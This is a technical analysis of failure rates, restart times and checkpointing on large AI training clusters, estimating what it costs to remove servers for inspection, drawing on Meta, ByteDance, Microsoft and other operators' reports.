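Runs on new kinds of accelerator tend to be interrupted much more often at first. *SIGMA* (2025), from Microsoft Research, reports 5.52 disruptions a day on a newly deployed cluster of just over 1,600 accelerators of an unnamed type. Per accelerator, that is about seven times the rate of unexpected stops in Llama 3's training. The largest jobs typically ran for 2.67 hours before a failure. Microsoft then began testing servers before each job and automated its response to faults. Between March and July 2025, the longest time a large job ran without a failure rose from 24 to 80 hours.

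Other operators have also seen rapid improvement. According to *Architecting for Hardware Diversity* (2026), the rate of training failures on Meta's AMD accelerators has more than halved from its peak, but the paper gives only the relative change. The *BlueLM-2.5-3B Technical Report* (2025) says the daily hardware failure rate in a cluster of thousands of GPUs fell from 2% to 0.1%. If these are percentages of servers, the rate fell from 20 to 1 per 1,000 servers per day.

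Operators choose what to publish, so these records are unlikely to be representative. Four of the eight rates in the table come from Meta. Several of the papers also present a system for making training more reliable, which gives their authors a reason to choose periods when the system worked well. None of the records covers a production run of several months on 100,000 accelerators, the case that matters most for inspecting a frontier model.

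Operators also use similar terms for different events. *SIGMA* reports one "stability" incident in 75 days of training on 2,048 accelerators, but this count covers problems with the training process and excludes hardware failures. *Robust LLM Training Infrastructure at ByteDance* cites Llama 3 for a hardware failure every 2.78 hours, but that figure includes Meta's planned stops and software bugs. Confirmed and suspected hardware problems alone interrupted Llama 3's training about every four hours.

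### A failure every 18 minutes, or every 50

Meta has published two figures that imply very different failure rates for a cluster of 100,000 GPUs. Salpekar and colleagues state that such a cluster has a failure every 18 minutes, which is 80 a day across 12,500 servers, or 6.4 per 1,000 servers per day. In the same paper, they report only 2.3 per 1,000 servers per day for the 32,000-GPU run. At that rate, 100,000 GPUs would have about 29 failures a day, or one every 50 minutes.

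The difference greatly changes how much of its time an ordinary synchronous run spends training. Salpekar and colleagues assume that recovery takes ten minutes at this size. If a failure occurs every 18 minutes, eight minutes are left for training, which gives their figure of 44% effective training time. If a failure occurs every 50 minutes, the same calculation gives 80%.

The source of the 18-minute figure is unclear. The paper's introduction calls it an estimate, while a later section attributes it to production data. Meta's larger research cluster had 6.50 failures per 1,000 servers per day, which would mean one failure every 17.7 minutes on 12,500 servers. Someone may have scaled up that older cluster's rate to get 18 minutes, but no source says so, and the match could be a coincidence.

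The larger cluster might also really be less reliable per server. Microsoft and others have found that new clusters can fail several times as often as mature ones, and Meta had already removed many faults from its 32,000-GPU run. A cluster of 100,000 GPUs also needs more network equipment because it spans several buildings. These factors make a higher rate plausible, though none of the sources measures how much they contributed.

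Outside estimates fall between Meta's two figures. *From Detection to Recovery* cites an estimate of one failure roughly every 30 minutes at 100,000 GPUs, and Llama 3's failure rate would give the same figure at that scale.

*MCCL* (2026), a paper on communication between accelerators, cites another estimate, based on network links alone, that if each link lasted five years on average, the first failure would probably come within half an hour. Real links seem to cause far fewer stops. With one link per GPU, the five-year assumption predicts about 1,300 link failures in ten weeks on 32,000 GPUs, but Salpekar and colleagues attribute only 36 interruptions to switches and cables. Some of the 61 communication timeouts they list separately may also be network faults, but counting all of them would raise the total only to 97.

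For an established cluster, 50 minutes between interruptions seems the better guess, since it comes from a described run with a list of causes. For a new cluster or new hardware, 18 minutes is plausible and may even be optimistic. The 18-minute figure is also the paper's main argument for a new training method, which is more useful the more often training fails.

One stop a day for inspection would increase the number of interruptions by about 1% if failures come every 18 minutes and by about 3% if they come every 50 minutes. On a cluster the size of Llama 3's, with about eight unexpected stops a day, the increase would be 13%. These percentages compare only the number of stops, and a planned stop should be less disruptive than a failure.

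### How many interruptions remove a machine

An operator's total number of interruptions overstates how often it has had to replace a server, because some interruptions are resolved without removing one. Across 19 ByteDance jobs on at least 9,600 GPUs, *Robust LLM Training Infrastructure at ByteDance* found that retrying resolved 23% of failures and restoring an earlier version of the code fixed another 9%. In the two production runs, the operator removed machines in 143 of 175 incidents and 80 of 125, counting manual restarts.

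A single bad server can also cause many interruptions. In Meta's 32,000-GPU run, Salpekar and colleagues traced 37 interruptions caused by numerical errors to seven servers. *Collective Communication for 100k+ GPUs* (2025) describes a Meta job on about 8,000 GPUs that had to restart repeatedly until engineers found and isolated one faulty server. Failures like these are concentrated on weak servers, whereas a random inspection would mostly remove good ones.

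ByteDance sometimes removes good servers along with faulty ones. When a job hangs or slows down without a clear cause, ByteDance's software removes a group of suspect servers, like the six in the case described earlier. In a 9,600-GPU job, a typical group has eight servers, of which only one or two are faulty.

The two production runs had 24 incidents of this kind in about four months. If each involved eight servers, ByteDance removed about 190, of which roughly 150 were healthy. That is about half the size of the 299-server sample discussed earlier, yet both runs still reached up to 97% effective training time. The estimate is rough because group sizes vary. The software also removed these servers when training was already disrupted. Still, the estimate suggests that a large run with spare machines can lose many healthy servers without much harm.

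ByteDance also avoids extra stops by holding non-urgent changes until the next failure and applying them during the recovery. If no failure occurs within a set time, 24 hours by default, the system stops the run and applies the changes anyway. An operator could handle inspections the same way, removing the chosen server the next time training stopped for another reason. If a spare was ready, the removal would add little or no downtime.

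On a cluster like Llama 3's, the average wait for an interruption would be about three hours, and on 100,000 GPUs it would probably be less than one. Inspectors would have to watch the chosen server until then, because an owner with a few hours' notice might be able to swap it for a clean one.

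## Measured times to restart a run and return a machine

After an operator stops a run to remove a server, restarting training takes about ten minutes on a well-prepared cluster and more than half an hour otherwise. The server is out of use for much longer, since testing it before reuse can take several hours. Operators have timed restarts in some detail but have published much less about how long removed servers stay out of use or whether they work properly when returned.

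### A restart at 98,000 GPUs

Salpekar and colleagues break a restart at Meta into four stages.

The operator first finds a replacement for the missing machine. In Meta's simplest procedure, the job returns all its GPUs to the company's internal cloud and requests a complete new set, which takes up to five minutes. If a few GPUs are already standing by, the job replaces only the missing ones, and this stage is much shorter.

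All GPUs then rebuild their connections to one another, which takes 17 seconds with 16,000 GPUs and about 200 seconds with 98,000. The time therefore grows faster than the number of GPUs. Meta had already modified its communication software to speed this up.

Next, the servers start the training software, run a health check and load the checkpoint. The time this takes hardly depends on cluster size.

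When training resumes, the first step takes about 200 seconds instead of the usual 20, because the software still has to compile code and prepare batches of data.

At this size, the whole restart takes up to ten minutes. Making the connections and running the first step take nearly seven of those minutes, and a hot spare shortens neither. Meta's breakdown excludes the time spent noticing a failure, finding the faulty machine and repeating lost work, so a planned removal, which avoids all three, could still take ten minutes.

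The figure is less certain than it looks because Meta lacked the resources to repeat its largest experiments, and some stages vary a lot between attempts, especially the first step after a job receives a completely new set of GPUs.

### Slow running after a restart

*Beam Model Technical Report* covers many more restarts, on a smaller cluster. Reflection trained the model on 6,144 GPUs for 21.9 days, and the run recovered from 103 interruptions. The median time from an interruption to the first new step was 9.7 minutes. Detecting the failure, shutting down the job and rescheduling it took 5.5 minutes of this, and starting the training software took the other 4.2. Restarting after a planned removal would skip only the detection, so it would take between 4.2 and 9.7 minutes.

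After a restart, however, the run typically took 34 minutes to reach 90% of its normal speed and 50 minutes to reach 95%. In 19 cases it crashed again before it had fully recovered.

Reflection estimates the time lost to a typical restart at roughly an hour, but the run was making progress for most of that hour. A rough calculation from its utilization figures gives a smaller loss, about 33 minutes of full-speed training per recovery. The GPUs reached 21% of their theoretical peak at steady speed and averaged 18% over all steps, and Reflection attributes the difference to the slow periods after restarts. The run therefore lost one seventh of about 400 hours of training, or 57 hours, over 103 recoveries. Both percentages are rounded, so the true loss per recovery could be anywhere from about 20 to 45 minutes.

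If other clusters behave the same way, the slow period loses about three times as much training time as the stop itself. The slowdown may be peculiar to Reflection's setup, though. In Meta's experiment with partial restarts, throughput returned to its earlier level once the missing replica had rejoined. An operator would do well to measure the slowdown on its own runs before agreeing to an inspection schedule, because it could determine whether a removal loses ten minutes of training time or forty.

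Reflection also made a planned stop before the last 20% of the steps and relaunched the run with the fixes that had accumulated, including better fault detection and a different checkpoint schedule. The share of time spent on lasting progress rose from 73.2% to 92.3%. An operator could likewise install fixes during an inspection stop.

### Preparing the replacement in advance

A new server can't join a run until it has the right software. *FFTrainer* (Zhao, Wang and colleagues, 2025) timed this setup separately from the rest of a restart, on 128 GPUs in 16 servers. With an existing recovery system, a restart took 994 seconds. Detecting the failure took 15 seconds, and restoring the connections and the training state took 166. The other 813 seconds (82%) went to setting up a container for the training software on the new server (392 seconds) and installing the software in it (421 seconds).

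Zhao and colleagues then built a system that installs everything beforehand, saves the training state after every step and sets up connections more simply. It restarted the same job in 29 seconds. In a planned removal, any operator could get the largest part of that time saving without a new system by preparing the replacement server while the run is still training.

The cluster was much smaller than frontier clusters, so the 29-second time probably wouldn't hold at 100,000 accelerators. But good communication software can matter more than cluster size. Zhao and colleagues cite a case in which setting up connections took 1,000 seconds with 2,048 GPUs, while Meta needed 17 seconds with about eight times as many.

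### ByteDance's recovery system

*Robust LLM Training Infrastructure at ByteDance* describes a system that combines fast detection, prepared spares and frequent checkpoints in production.

The system checks the health of every machine every few seconds. It detects a crashed operating system within 2 seconds, a lost GPU within 10 seconds and a network fault within 30 to 60 seconds. Without these checks, the training software would typically wait about ten minutes before timing out on an unresponsive machine.

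If the checks point clearly to one machine, the system removes it immediately. For other crashes, it stops the run and tests the machines. If the tests find nothing, it restarts the run, and if the restart fails, it goes back to an earlier version of the code. When a job hangs, the system compares what the training processes on all machines are doing. Most healthy machines will be stuck at the same point, so it uses those that differ to identify the suspect group. Before the system existed, engineers needed more than an hour and a half to diagnose one hang manually and more than eight hours of stress tests to find GPUs that were silently miscalculating.

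Each standby machine tests itself, installs the training software and then sleeps at low power until the system wakes it. ByteDance keeps enough of them to cover the simultaneous failures it expects in 99% of cases, which came to four machines for a job on 1,024.

To limit lost work, the system saves a checkpoint after every step. It keeps copies in the memory of other machines, chosen so that removing a whole suspect group doesn't destroy both a checkpoint and its copy. Checkpointing this way slows training by less than 1%.

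ByteDance timed restarts on up to 16,384 GPUs. At that size, shutting down the job and scheduling it from scratch took 768 seconds. When engineers changed only the code and kept the same machines, the restart took 65 seconds. Replacing machines with standbys gave a similar speedup, up to 10.87 times. These figures measure scheduling time, so they may leave out the slow first step that Meta includes.

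ByteDance's three-month run lost more time per incident than the restart tests suggest. Its effective training time was 97%, so it lost 3%, or about 65 hours. This averages about 22 minutes for each of the 175 listed incidents, or somewhat less if the unlisted retries are counted. If a restart takes only a minute or two, most of the loss must come from diagnosis, failed attempts and repeated work, which a planned removal largely avoids.

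Automation made a similar difference at Microsoft. According to *SIGMA*, the average time to resume training after an interruption fell from 2.52 hours in March 2025, when staff handled every recovery by hand, to about ten minutes in July, when software handled almost all of them.

### A smaller operator with three spares

The 504-GPU cluster in *From Detection to Recovery* had less automation and few spares. Its training job needed 60 of the 63 servers, and operators often used the remaining three for other work.

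In 23 abnormal terminations, the operators lost an average of 0.98 hours of completed work each time, or 22.6 hours in total, which was 1.7% of their training time. They lost so much because they saved a checkpoint only every 2.2 hours for most of the run, although saving one took just 18 to 32 seconds. Saving a checkpoint right before a planned removal would therefore reduce the loss from about an hour to about half a minute.

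Loading the checkpoint and training data after a restart took another 33 minutes on average, over three times as long as Meta's entire restart on about 200 times as many GPUs. The storage system delivered only about a fifth of its maximum speed because read requests had to queue, so a faster network alone would probably not have helped much. The larger cluster still loses far more accelerator time, because ten minutes on 98,000 GPUs is over 16,000 GPU-hours, compared with 264 GPU-hours for 33 minutes on 480 GPUs.

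The full interruptions lasted longer still, with a median of 1.9 hours for the four cases in which an automatic retry succeeded and 3.3 hours for the 17 that staff resolved by hand. The longest took 53 hours. Recovery was particularly slow at night and on weekends, when staff could not respond immediately. Inspectors could spare a small operator much of this delay by removing servers only while staff are on duty, even if they keep the exact day secret.

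### What a planned removal avoids

The table sorts these measurements by stage. The last column is an inference, since none of the operators timed a removal for inspection.

| Stage | Measured time | In a planned removal |
|---|---|---|
| Noticing the failure | 2–60 seconds at ByteDance, or about 10 minutes if the software waits for a timeout | Avoided |
| Finding the faulty machine | 2–15 minutes at ByteDance if there is a clear error, over 90 minutes for one hang | Avoided |
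| Repeating lost work | 59 minutes on average in the 504-GPU cluster | Avoided by saving a checkpoint first |
| Finding and preparing a replacement | Up to 5 minutes at Meta, 13.5 minutes in the test by Zhao and colleagues | Possible before the run stops |
| Rebuilding connections | 17 seconds with 16,000 GPUs, about 200 with 98,000 | Remains |
| Loading the checkpoint and data | 33 minutes on average in the 504-GPU cluster | Remains |
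| First step | About 200 seconds with 98,000 GPUs | Remains |
| Regaining full speed | 50 minutes to reach 95% at Reflection | Probably remains |

A planned removal helps small operators most, because lost work and slow human responses make up much of their downtime. On a cluster of 100,000 accelerators with good automation, most of the remaining downtime is spent reconnecting all the machines and completing the first training step, and advance notice does little to shorten either.

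### Testing a server before it returns

The removed server goes through a longer process. Staff take it out of the scheduling system, shut it down, disconnect it and open it for the inspector. Afterwards they reassemble it, reconnect its power, cooling and network, start it up, and test it before it joins the pool of spares. Operators have published times for restarting and testing servers, but apparently not for disconnecting and refitting them.

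The shortest published time is 0.3 hours (18 minutes), from *Story of Two GPUs* (2025), a study of failures in NVIDIA's A100 and H100 GPUs. This is the expected time to reset a server after a GPU error, in which operators let the server finish or drop its current jobs, reboot it and run a health check. Nobody touches the hardware in a successful reset, so returning an inspected server would take at least this long. If the health check fails, the server stays out of service until staff replace the GPU.

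Microsoft's tests take longer. *SIGMA* reports that validating a server took an average of 4.45 hours in August 2025, down from 28.75 hours in March. The whole cycle, including fault detection, fell from 55.54 to 5.04 hours. The 5.04 hours do not include repairs, which often take several days. When a server breaks down, Microsoft moves its work to another physical machine and tests that one, and the calculation assumes that such a machine is available immediately. The paper's overview gives 11.87 hours for the full cycle, perhaps because it includes some of the waiting.

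The validation time is the useful figure here for an inspection. Microsoft had good reason to test thoroughly because its accelerators were a new type and many of its jobs had failed within 5 to 20 minutes of starting, often before training began. An operator with mature hardware might accept a shorter test.

Shavit assumes for planning purposes that one person takes 16 hours to inspect a server. Adding 0.3 hours for the reboot and 4.5 for validation gives a turnaround time of roughly 21 hours, plus the time for disconnecting, refitting and any transport. If eight inspectors work in parallel, the inspection takes two hours, which is less than the operator's tests take, and the total falls to about seven hours. Turnaround would take longer if inspectors don't work around the clock.

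The replacement server may also be slightly slower than the original. Reflection grades its servers and trains on the best ones in each rack. If an inspector removes one of these, the operator has to replace it with a lower-graded one, which could slow the whole run. Reflection doesn't report how large the differences are.

### Does handling cause new faults?

Inspectors will mostly remove working servers. If opening and moving them sometimes causes faults, frequent inspections could make a cluster less reliable. None of the operators' records include the number of faults per removal, so the evidence is indirect.

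*Could Underwater Data Centers Pose a Risk to AI Treaty Verification?* (Teague, Rajmohan and Muehlhaeuser, 2026) reviews Microsoft's Project Natick, which sealed 864 servers in a steel capsule and kept them on the seabed off Orkney from 2018 to 2020. Fewer than 1% of the servers failed, about one eighth the rate in comparable facilities on land. Microsoft attributed the low failure rate to the capsule's dry nitrogen atmosphere, which prevents corrosion, and to the absence of people, who can bump into servers, pull cables or make mistakes during maintenance.

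Microsoft's comparison is weak evidence about inspections. Microsoft changed the atmosphere and removed the staff at the same time, so nobody can tell how much each contributed to the difference in failures. The comparison rests on a single capsule and at most eight failed servers. The servers contained no GPUs and didn't train large models. Even if people caused the entire difference, the result would be a failure rate over two years of normal operation, which doesn't measure how often removing a server damages it.

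Handling can also repair faults. Teague and colleagues note that technicians in GPU clusters often fix network problems by unplugging an optical transceiver and plugging it back in, or by cleaning dust off a fiber. They consider the need for such work a severe obstacle to training a frontier model under water. It also suggests that these connections are delicate and that technicians should check them after refitting a server that was removed for inspection.

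Records from new clusters support this. *2 OLMo 2 Furious* (2025), a report on training a family of open language models, describes how the developers found badly seated cables, among other problems, during an initial test period. Technicians could also seat cables badly when they refit an inspected server. Before every job, the developers also ran a quick check in which the assigned GPUs multiplied two arrays of numbers. Such a check can catch a GPU that doesn't work at all, but it may miss one that is slow or has a poor network connection.

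In *Guard*, Liu, Patni and colleagues (2026) found that servers at Amazon could pass the standard tests and still slow down an entire training run. In one case, a network adapter had failed and the communication software had redirected its traffic through another adapter without raising an alarm. Each training step took 8.7 seconds instead of 8.4. At that rate, the whole run loses about 50 minutes a day, as much as five restarts of ten minutes each. If technicians reconnected an inspected server badly and nobody noticed for a day, the run could therefore lose far more time to the fault than to the removal.

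Poor cooling can have a similar effect. In one example from Liu and colleagues, a GPU's clock speed dropped from 1.93 to 1.38 gigahertz as its temperature rose from 50 to 77 °C. Technicians would therefore also have to refit the cooling equipment properly after a close inspection. Amazon responded to such cases by testing servers with workloads that imitate real training before returning them to service, and by watching for unusually slow servers during the run.

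Even thorough tests miss some faults, so a machine that passes may still be faulty. ByteDance found that NVIDIA's diagnostic tool identified only 70% of the machines that silently produced wrong results. At Meta, investigating such errors took from several hours to multiple days. Neither company links these faults to handling.

An inspection can also cause problems without damaging anything. At ByteDance, the same diagnostic tool once removed a setting that had fixed the GPUs' clock speed, so the GPUs ran more slowly and slowed training. On the 504-GPU cluster, staff replaced some hardware but did not renew the associated GPU software licenses. The affected servers could not rejoin the pool, and automatic restarts failed for hours because too few servers were available. The operators later switched to licenses that weren't tied to particular machines. Inspectors who replace an accelerator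 or run their own software on a server could cause similar problems.

An operator can limit these risks by having an inspected server run lower-priority jobs, as Reflection's spares do, for a few days before it rejoins the main run. If the server turned out to be slow or faulty in that time, it would hold up a small job instead of 100,000 accelerators.

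## Calculating the cost of a planned removal

With a hot spare, removing one server from a run on 100,000 accelerators wastes roughly 10,000 to 17,000 accelerator-hours. Without a spare or elastic training, removing it for a day wastes 2.4 million accelerator-hours. Both figures are calculated from published inputs.

### Failures and planned removals compared

A failure is equally likely at any point between two checkpoints, so on average it destroys half an interval of work. The operator also loses the time it takes to notice the failure and restart the run:

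cost of a failure = detection time + checkpoint interval ÷ 2 + restart time

A planned removal replaces the first two terms with the time needed to save one checkpoint:

cost of a planned removal = save time + restart time

*Sparing Strategies to Minimize Reliability Impact on Large Training Jobs* (Quirk, Lennie and Ardestani, 2026) gives the values that Meta uses for planning. Detecting a failure takes 60 seconds, the run saves a checkpoint every 250 seconds, a save takes 50 milliseconds, and a restart takes six minutes. A failure therefore loses 545 seconds on average (60 for detection, 125 for half a checkpoint interval, and 360 for the restart), while a planned removal loses only the 360 seconds for the restart. On 100,000 accelerators, a failure loses about 15,100 accelerator-hours and a planned removal loses 10,000.

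The six minutes apply to a cluster of about 74,000 GPUs. At 98,000 GPUs, Salpekar and colleagues measured restarts of up to ten minutes, so ten minutes is the safer assumption for a cluster of 100,000. With that restart time, the run loses about 13 minutes to a failure and ten to a planned removal.

Planning a removal helps more when the operator rarely saves checkpoints. In the 504-GPU run described in *From Detection to Recovery*, repeating lost work took almost twice as long on average as reloading the checkpoint and data, so a planned removal would have avoided almost two thirds of the lost time. With Meta's values, it avoids only a third.

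The 50-millisecond save time may be too low for a planned removal. Saxena, Hukerikar and colleagues (2024), in *Optimal Checkpoint Interval with Availability as an Objective Function*, distinguish the full save from its "exposed" part, during which training has to pause. On large systems the pause typically lasts seconds, while the full save continues in the background for several minutes. An operator removing a server has to wait for the full save to finish. The run loses those minutes even if training continues during the wait, because it has to repeat that work after the restart.

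Published save times suggest the wait is usually short compared with a ten-minute restart. The 504-GPU run took 18 to 32 seconds to write a checkpoint, and Epoch AI estimates 2.5 seconds for Llama 3.1 405B.

### How often to save a checkpoint

Frequent checkpoints reduce the work lost in a failure, but each one takes time to save. The standard compromise is the Young–Daly rule, named after J. W. Young and J. T. Daly, who published versions of it in 1974 and 2006.

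Saxena and colleagues derive it in a few lines. Let F be the mean time between failures, I the checkpoint interval and S the save time. Between two failures, the run saves F/I times, which takes S × F/I in total. The failure then destroys I/2 of work. A longer interval reduces the time spent saving but increases the lost work, and the sum is smallest when the two are equal. That gives

best checkpoint interval = √(2 × S × F)

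In the 504-GPU run, a save took 18 seconds and training ended abnormally every 56.2 hours on average. The rule gives an interval of 45 minutes, but for most of the run the operators saved only every 133.5 minutes. By the model's estimate, saving and lost work took 2.2% of their time, compared with about 1.3% at the recommended interval. Smaller deviations add much less. In the last phase of training, the interval was 1.4 times the recommended one, and the share of time lost was only 0.1 percentage points above the minimum.

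Meta's planning values depart further from the rule. Quirk and colleagues assume that each two-GPU tray fails once every 20,000 hours and that each rack has a separate fault once every 10,000 hours, so something fails about every 31 minutes across their 1,024 racks. If a save takes 50 milliseconds, the rule gives a checkpoint interval of 14 seconds, but Meta plans for 250 seconds.

None of the sources explains the difference, but there are several plausible reasons. A training step at this scale takes about 20 seconds, and the run can save at most one checkpoint per step. The background copy may also need most of the 250 seconds. Slow fault detection is another reason to wait longer between checkpoints. If a fault goes unnoticed for longer than the checkpoint interval, the newest checkpoints may contain its effects, and the run has to go back to an older one. In such cases, Saxena and colleagues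 find that the best interval is slightly longer than the detection time, which here would be just over a minute.

The checkpoint interval hardly affects the cost of a planned removal, because the operator saves a checkpoint especially for it.

### When restart time dominates

The Young–Daly rule ignores restart time, which is reasonable when restarts are short and failures rare. On very large clusters neither is true. Lee, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *SPARe*, a proposal for training through failures, therefore use a formula from Saxena and colleagues for availability, the share of elapsed time in which the run does useful work. With R for restart time, it is

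availability = (F − S × F/I) ÷ (F + I/2 + R)

The numerator is the running time between two failures minus the time spent saving. The denominator adds the lost work and the restart. Availability is highest when

I = S + √(S² + 2 × S × (F + R))

*Optimal Checkpointing Period* (2013) gives Daly's version of this rule, which is almost the same but also includes the time to restart a run. In practice, including it hardly changes the best interval. With an hour between failures, a one-second save and a four-minute restart, the interval rises from 1.41 to 1.48 minutes.

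Restart time affects availability much more than save time does. For a cluster of 100,000 accelerators with a failure every 50 minutes, a one-second save and a ten-minute restart, the formula gives an availability of 81.4%. Halving the save time raises this to 82.0%, while halving the restart time raises it to 88.7%. An operator who already checkpoints frequently can therefore gain little from faster saves.

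The formula gives higher values than the calculation by Salpekar and colleagues described earlier. For a failure every 18 minutes and a ten-minute restart, they report an effective training time of 44%, but the formula gives up to 64%. They include the restart in the 18 minutes, while the formula adds it to 18 minutes of running time. The gap is small when failures are rare. At one failure every 50 minutes, the two methods give 80% and 83% if checkpoints take no time.

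Lee and colleagues expect restarts to become the main problem as clusters grow, because larger clusters fail more often and take longer to reconnect. For 600,000 GPUs, they project a failure every five minutes and assume that each restart takes 60 minutes. In their simulation, a run that relied on checkpoints alone completed only a few steps in the time other methods needed to finish training, because a restart would rarely finish before the next failure. The 60-minute assumption is deliberately harsh, at six times the restart time Meta measured on 98,000 GPUs.

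Planned removals also waste more accelerator-hours as a cluster grows. If a cluster doubles in size, each minute of standstill wastes twice as many accelerator-hours, and the stop lasts longer. If restart time grew in proportion to cluster size, doubling the cluster would quadruple the accelerator-hours lost per stop. The real increase should be smaller, because Meta found that some parts of a restart, such as loading the checkpoint, take about as long on a large cluster as on a small one.

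### Epoch AI's argument about checkpoints in memory

Epoch AI is more optimistic about scale. Its analysis uses the same trade-off between saving checkpoints and losing work, and assumes that each GPU fails once in 50,000 hours, based on the Llama 3.1 run. For that run, its model gives an optimal checkpoint interval of four minutes and a total loss of 2.1%.

Epoch AI then estimates how large a cluster could become before failures came as fast as it could save checkpoints. If saving a checkpoint to storage takes 2.5 seconds, Epoch AI's estimate for Llama 3.1, the limit is about 70 million GPUs. If each GPU instead copies its state over the network into the memory of four others, a save takes 0.32 seconds and the limit rises to about 560 million. A larger cluster would probably train a larger model, which takes longer to save, but it would also have more network capacity for the copies. With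 both effects included, the limit is in the billions of GPUs or higher.

Checkpoint copies in memory are safe only if they aren't all lost at once. Epoch AI calculates that several independent failures in the same few seconds are extremely unlikely. A power cut or a fire could still destroy every copy, so Epoch AI recommends also keeping some checkpoints in remote storage.

Epoch AI's formula counts saving and repeated work, however, but leaves out restart time. Epoch AI estimates that recovery in the Llama 3.1 run took about five minutes, and adding that to each failure would raise the loss from 2.1% to almost 5%. The omission matters more on larger clusters. For 100,000 GPUs with a failure every 30 minutes, Epoch AI's formula gives a loss of about 5%, while the availability formula with a ten-minute restart gives 28%. At a million GPUs, by Epoch AI's figures, a failure occurs every three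 minutes, so even a three-minute restart would leave at most half the time for training.

Epoch AI makes a good case that saving checkpoints won't limit the size of training runs. Failures might still limit it, depending on how quickly runs can restart or whether they can continue without the failed machines. Keeping checkpoints in memory does little to shorten the interruption from an inspection, because it takes only a second or two off the save before a planned removal and leaves most of the restart unchanged.

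The server that inspectors choose may hold copies of other machines' checkpoints, so before removing it, the operator has to make sure that those checkpoints are also stored elsewhere.

### The cost of absent machines

Standstill is only part of the cost, because the inspected server also does no training while it is away. As a share of the run's total capacity, this costs

(machines removed × turnaround time) ÷ (machines in the run × length of the run)

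Suppose inspectors remove 12 of a cluster's 12,500 servers in one week, and each is away for 24 hours. That is the average repair time in Meta's planning values and slightly more than the 21 hours estimated earlier for an inspection by one person. The cluster loses 12 × 24 = 288 server-hours out of 12,500 × 168 = 2.1 million, or 0.014%. Stopping the whole cluster for ten minutes loses about 2,080 server-hours, about seven times as much as the 12 absences combined.

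If the operator replaces the inspected servers with spares, the run keeps the same number of servers. But the spares were often doing other work, so the operator loses about the same number of server-hours on that work.

The formula counts only the machines that inspectors remove. If a removal stops other machines from doing useful work, their hours must be added. In Meta's experimental design, where one missing server stops a replica of 1,024 servers, the same 12 absences would remove 14% of the week's capacity if each replica waited the full 24 hours for its server. An operator would therefore rebuild the replica with a spare as soon as possible.

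In the worst case, the operator has no spare and the run can't continue with fewer machines. Removing one server for 24 hours then idles all 100,000 accelerators, which wastes 2.4 million accelerator-hours, as much as 144 ten-minute stops. If inspectors removed the 12 servers one after another, training would stop for 12 days. Removing them all at once would stop it for one day, as long as inspectors could examine all 12 in parallel.

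### Three ways to schedule removals

An operator with spares can choose when to stop the run. The simplest schedule has one stop per server. For n servers, the total standstill is

n × (save time + restart time)

With ten-minute stops, 12 servers a week cost 120 minutes of standstill, or 1.2% of the week.

The operator can also remove several servers in one stop. If each batch contains b servers, the standstill falls to

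(n ÷ b) × (save time + restart time)

A restart takes about as long with 12 replacements as with one, if they are all ready. Removing all 12 servers together therefore delays the run by ten minutes, or 0.1% of the week, but the operator needs 12 spares at once.

The third option, modeled on ByteDance's practice, is to remove the chosen server during a stop that a failure has already caused. This requires two spares, one for the failed machine and one for the chosen server. The precaution about checkpoint copies is especially important here because the failed machine has just lost its own state, and the chosen server may hold the only copy of it.

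If failures are independent of one another, the average wait for the next one equals the mean time between failures, no matter how long ago the last one happened. Some waits will be much longer. Inspectors will probably want a deadline D, after which the operator stops the run even without a failure. The chance of reaching the deadline is e^(−D/F), so the average standstill per server is

e^(−D/F) × (save time + restart time)

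With a failure every 50 minutes and a two-hour deadline, about 9% of removals reach the deadline before a failure occurs and need a separate stop. For 12 servers, these stops total 11 minutes a week. A four-hour deadline reduces that to one minute. On a cluster the size of Llama 3's, with an unexpected stop about every three hours, half of all removals would reach a two-hour deadline. The method therefore works best on the largest clusters, where each stop idles the most accelerators.

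| Schedule for 12 servers a week | Standstill per week | Servers away at the same time |
|---|---|---|
| One stop per server | 120 minutes | Up to 2, if evenly spaced |
| One stop for all 12 | 10 minutes | 12 |
| During failures, two-hour deadline | 11 minutes on average | Usually 2 or 3 |
| During failures, four-hour deadline | 1 minute on average | Usually 2 or 3 |

*Own calculation for 12,500 servers, a ten-minute stop, a 24-hour turnaround time and a failure every 50 minutes.*

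None of these schedules needs a second stop when an inspected server comes back, because the spare that replaced it during the first stop keeps its share of the model and its place in the network. The returning server becomes a spare and replaces the next machine that fails or that inspectors choose. One spare can therefore cover a long series of inspections, as long as each server comes back before the next one leaves.

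The operator needs a second stop only to put the original server back in its old place, for example because the spare is slower. Even then, the operator can usually wait for the next failure and swap the two servers while the run is already stopped.

### Where the assumptions could fail

The formulas assume that failures are independent, that every restart takes the same time and that a spare is always ready.

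Real failures are not fully independent. In the 504-GPU run, three of the 63 servers accounted for more than half of the times a server was left out of a training session. Operators left some servers out as a precaution, but the concentration suggests that a few weak servers cause many of the failures.

Failures also tend to cluster in time, with longer quiet periods in between. Lee and colleagues simulate this with a distribution fitted to records from older supercomputers, in which a new failure is most likely soon after the last one. With their distribution, the average wait for a failure would be 67 minutes, about a third longer than the 50-minute mean time between failures. More removals would then reach their deadline, but the cost of a stop wouldn't change.

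Restart times also vary, since some restarts fail and have to be repeated. In Reflection's run, 19 of 103 recoveries ended in another crash before the run was back to full speed. If the same share of planned stops needed a second restart, the average stop would last about 12 minutes instead of ten. This estimate is probably too high, because a run that has just failed may still contain the faulty machine, while a planned removal begins with a healthy run.

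The longest delay would come from having no spare machine ready, because a ten-minute stop would then last until another machine came back from repair or inspection, which could take hours. The number of spares an operator needs to make this unlikely depends on how often machines fail and how long repairs take.

### The price of a ten-minute stop

Stopping 100,000 accelerators for ten minutes wastes 16,667 accelerator-hours. Rental prices give a rough idea of what that time is worth. Sarı's *Cloud GPU Rental Price Index* tracks the posted prices of 75 cloud providers and reports medians for early November 2026.

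| Accelerator and type of rental | Price per hour | Ten-minute stop | 24-hour standstill |
|---|---|---|---|
| H100, reserved | $3.26 | $54,000 | $7.8 million |
| H100, on demand | $3.92 | $65,000 | $9.4 million |
| B200, on demand | $7.99 | $133,000 | $19.2 million |
| B300, reserved | $5.02 | $84,000 | $12.0 million |
| B300, on demand | $9.32 | $155,000 | $22.4 million |

*Own calculation for 100,000 accelerators, using median prices from Sarı.*

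The reserved prices better fit a company that trains for months. They may still be too high, because the index excludes negotiated contracts, and anyone renting 100,000 accelerators would negotiate. A company that owns its cluster pays no rent, but it loses computing time it could have used or sold. The prices don't include whatever a company loses by finishing its model later.

Prices also change quickly and differ between indexes. *Бульбашка ШІ тримається упевнено* (Сизов, 2026) reports that at the beginning of December the B200 was priced at $8.92 an hour in one index, up from $6.38 three months earlier, and at $6.62 in another. A ten-minute stop would cost about $149,000 at the higher price and $110,000 at the lower.

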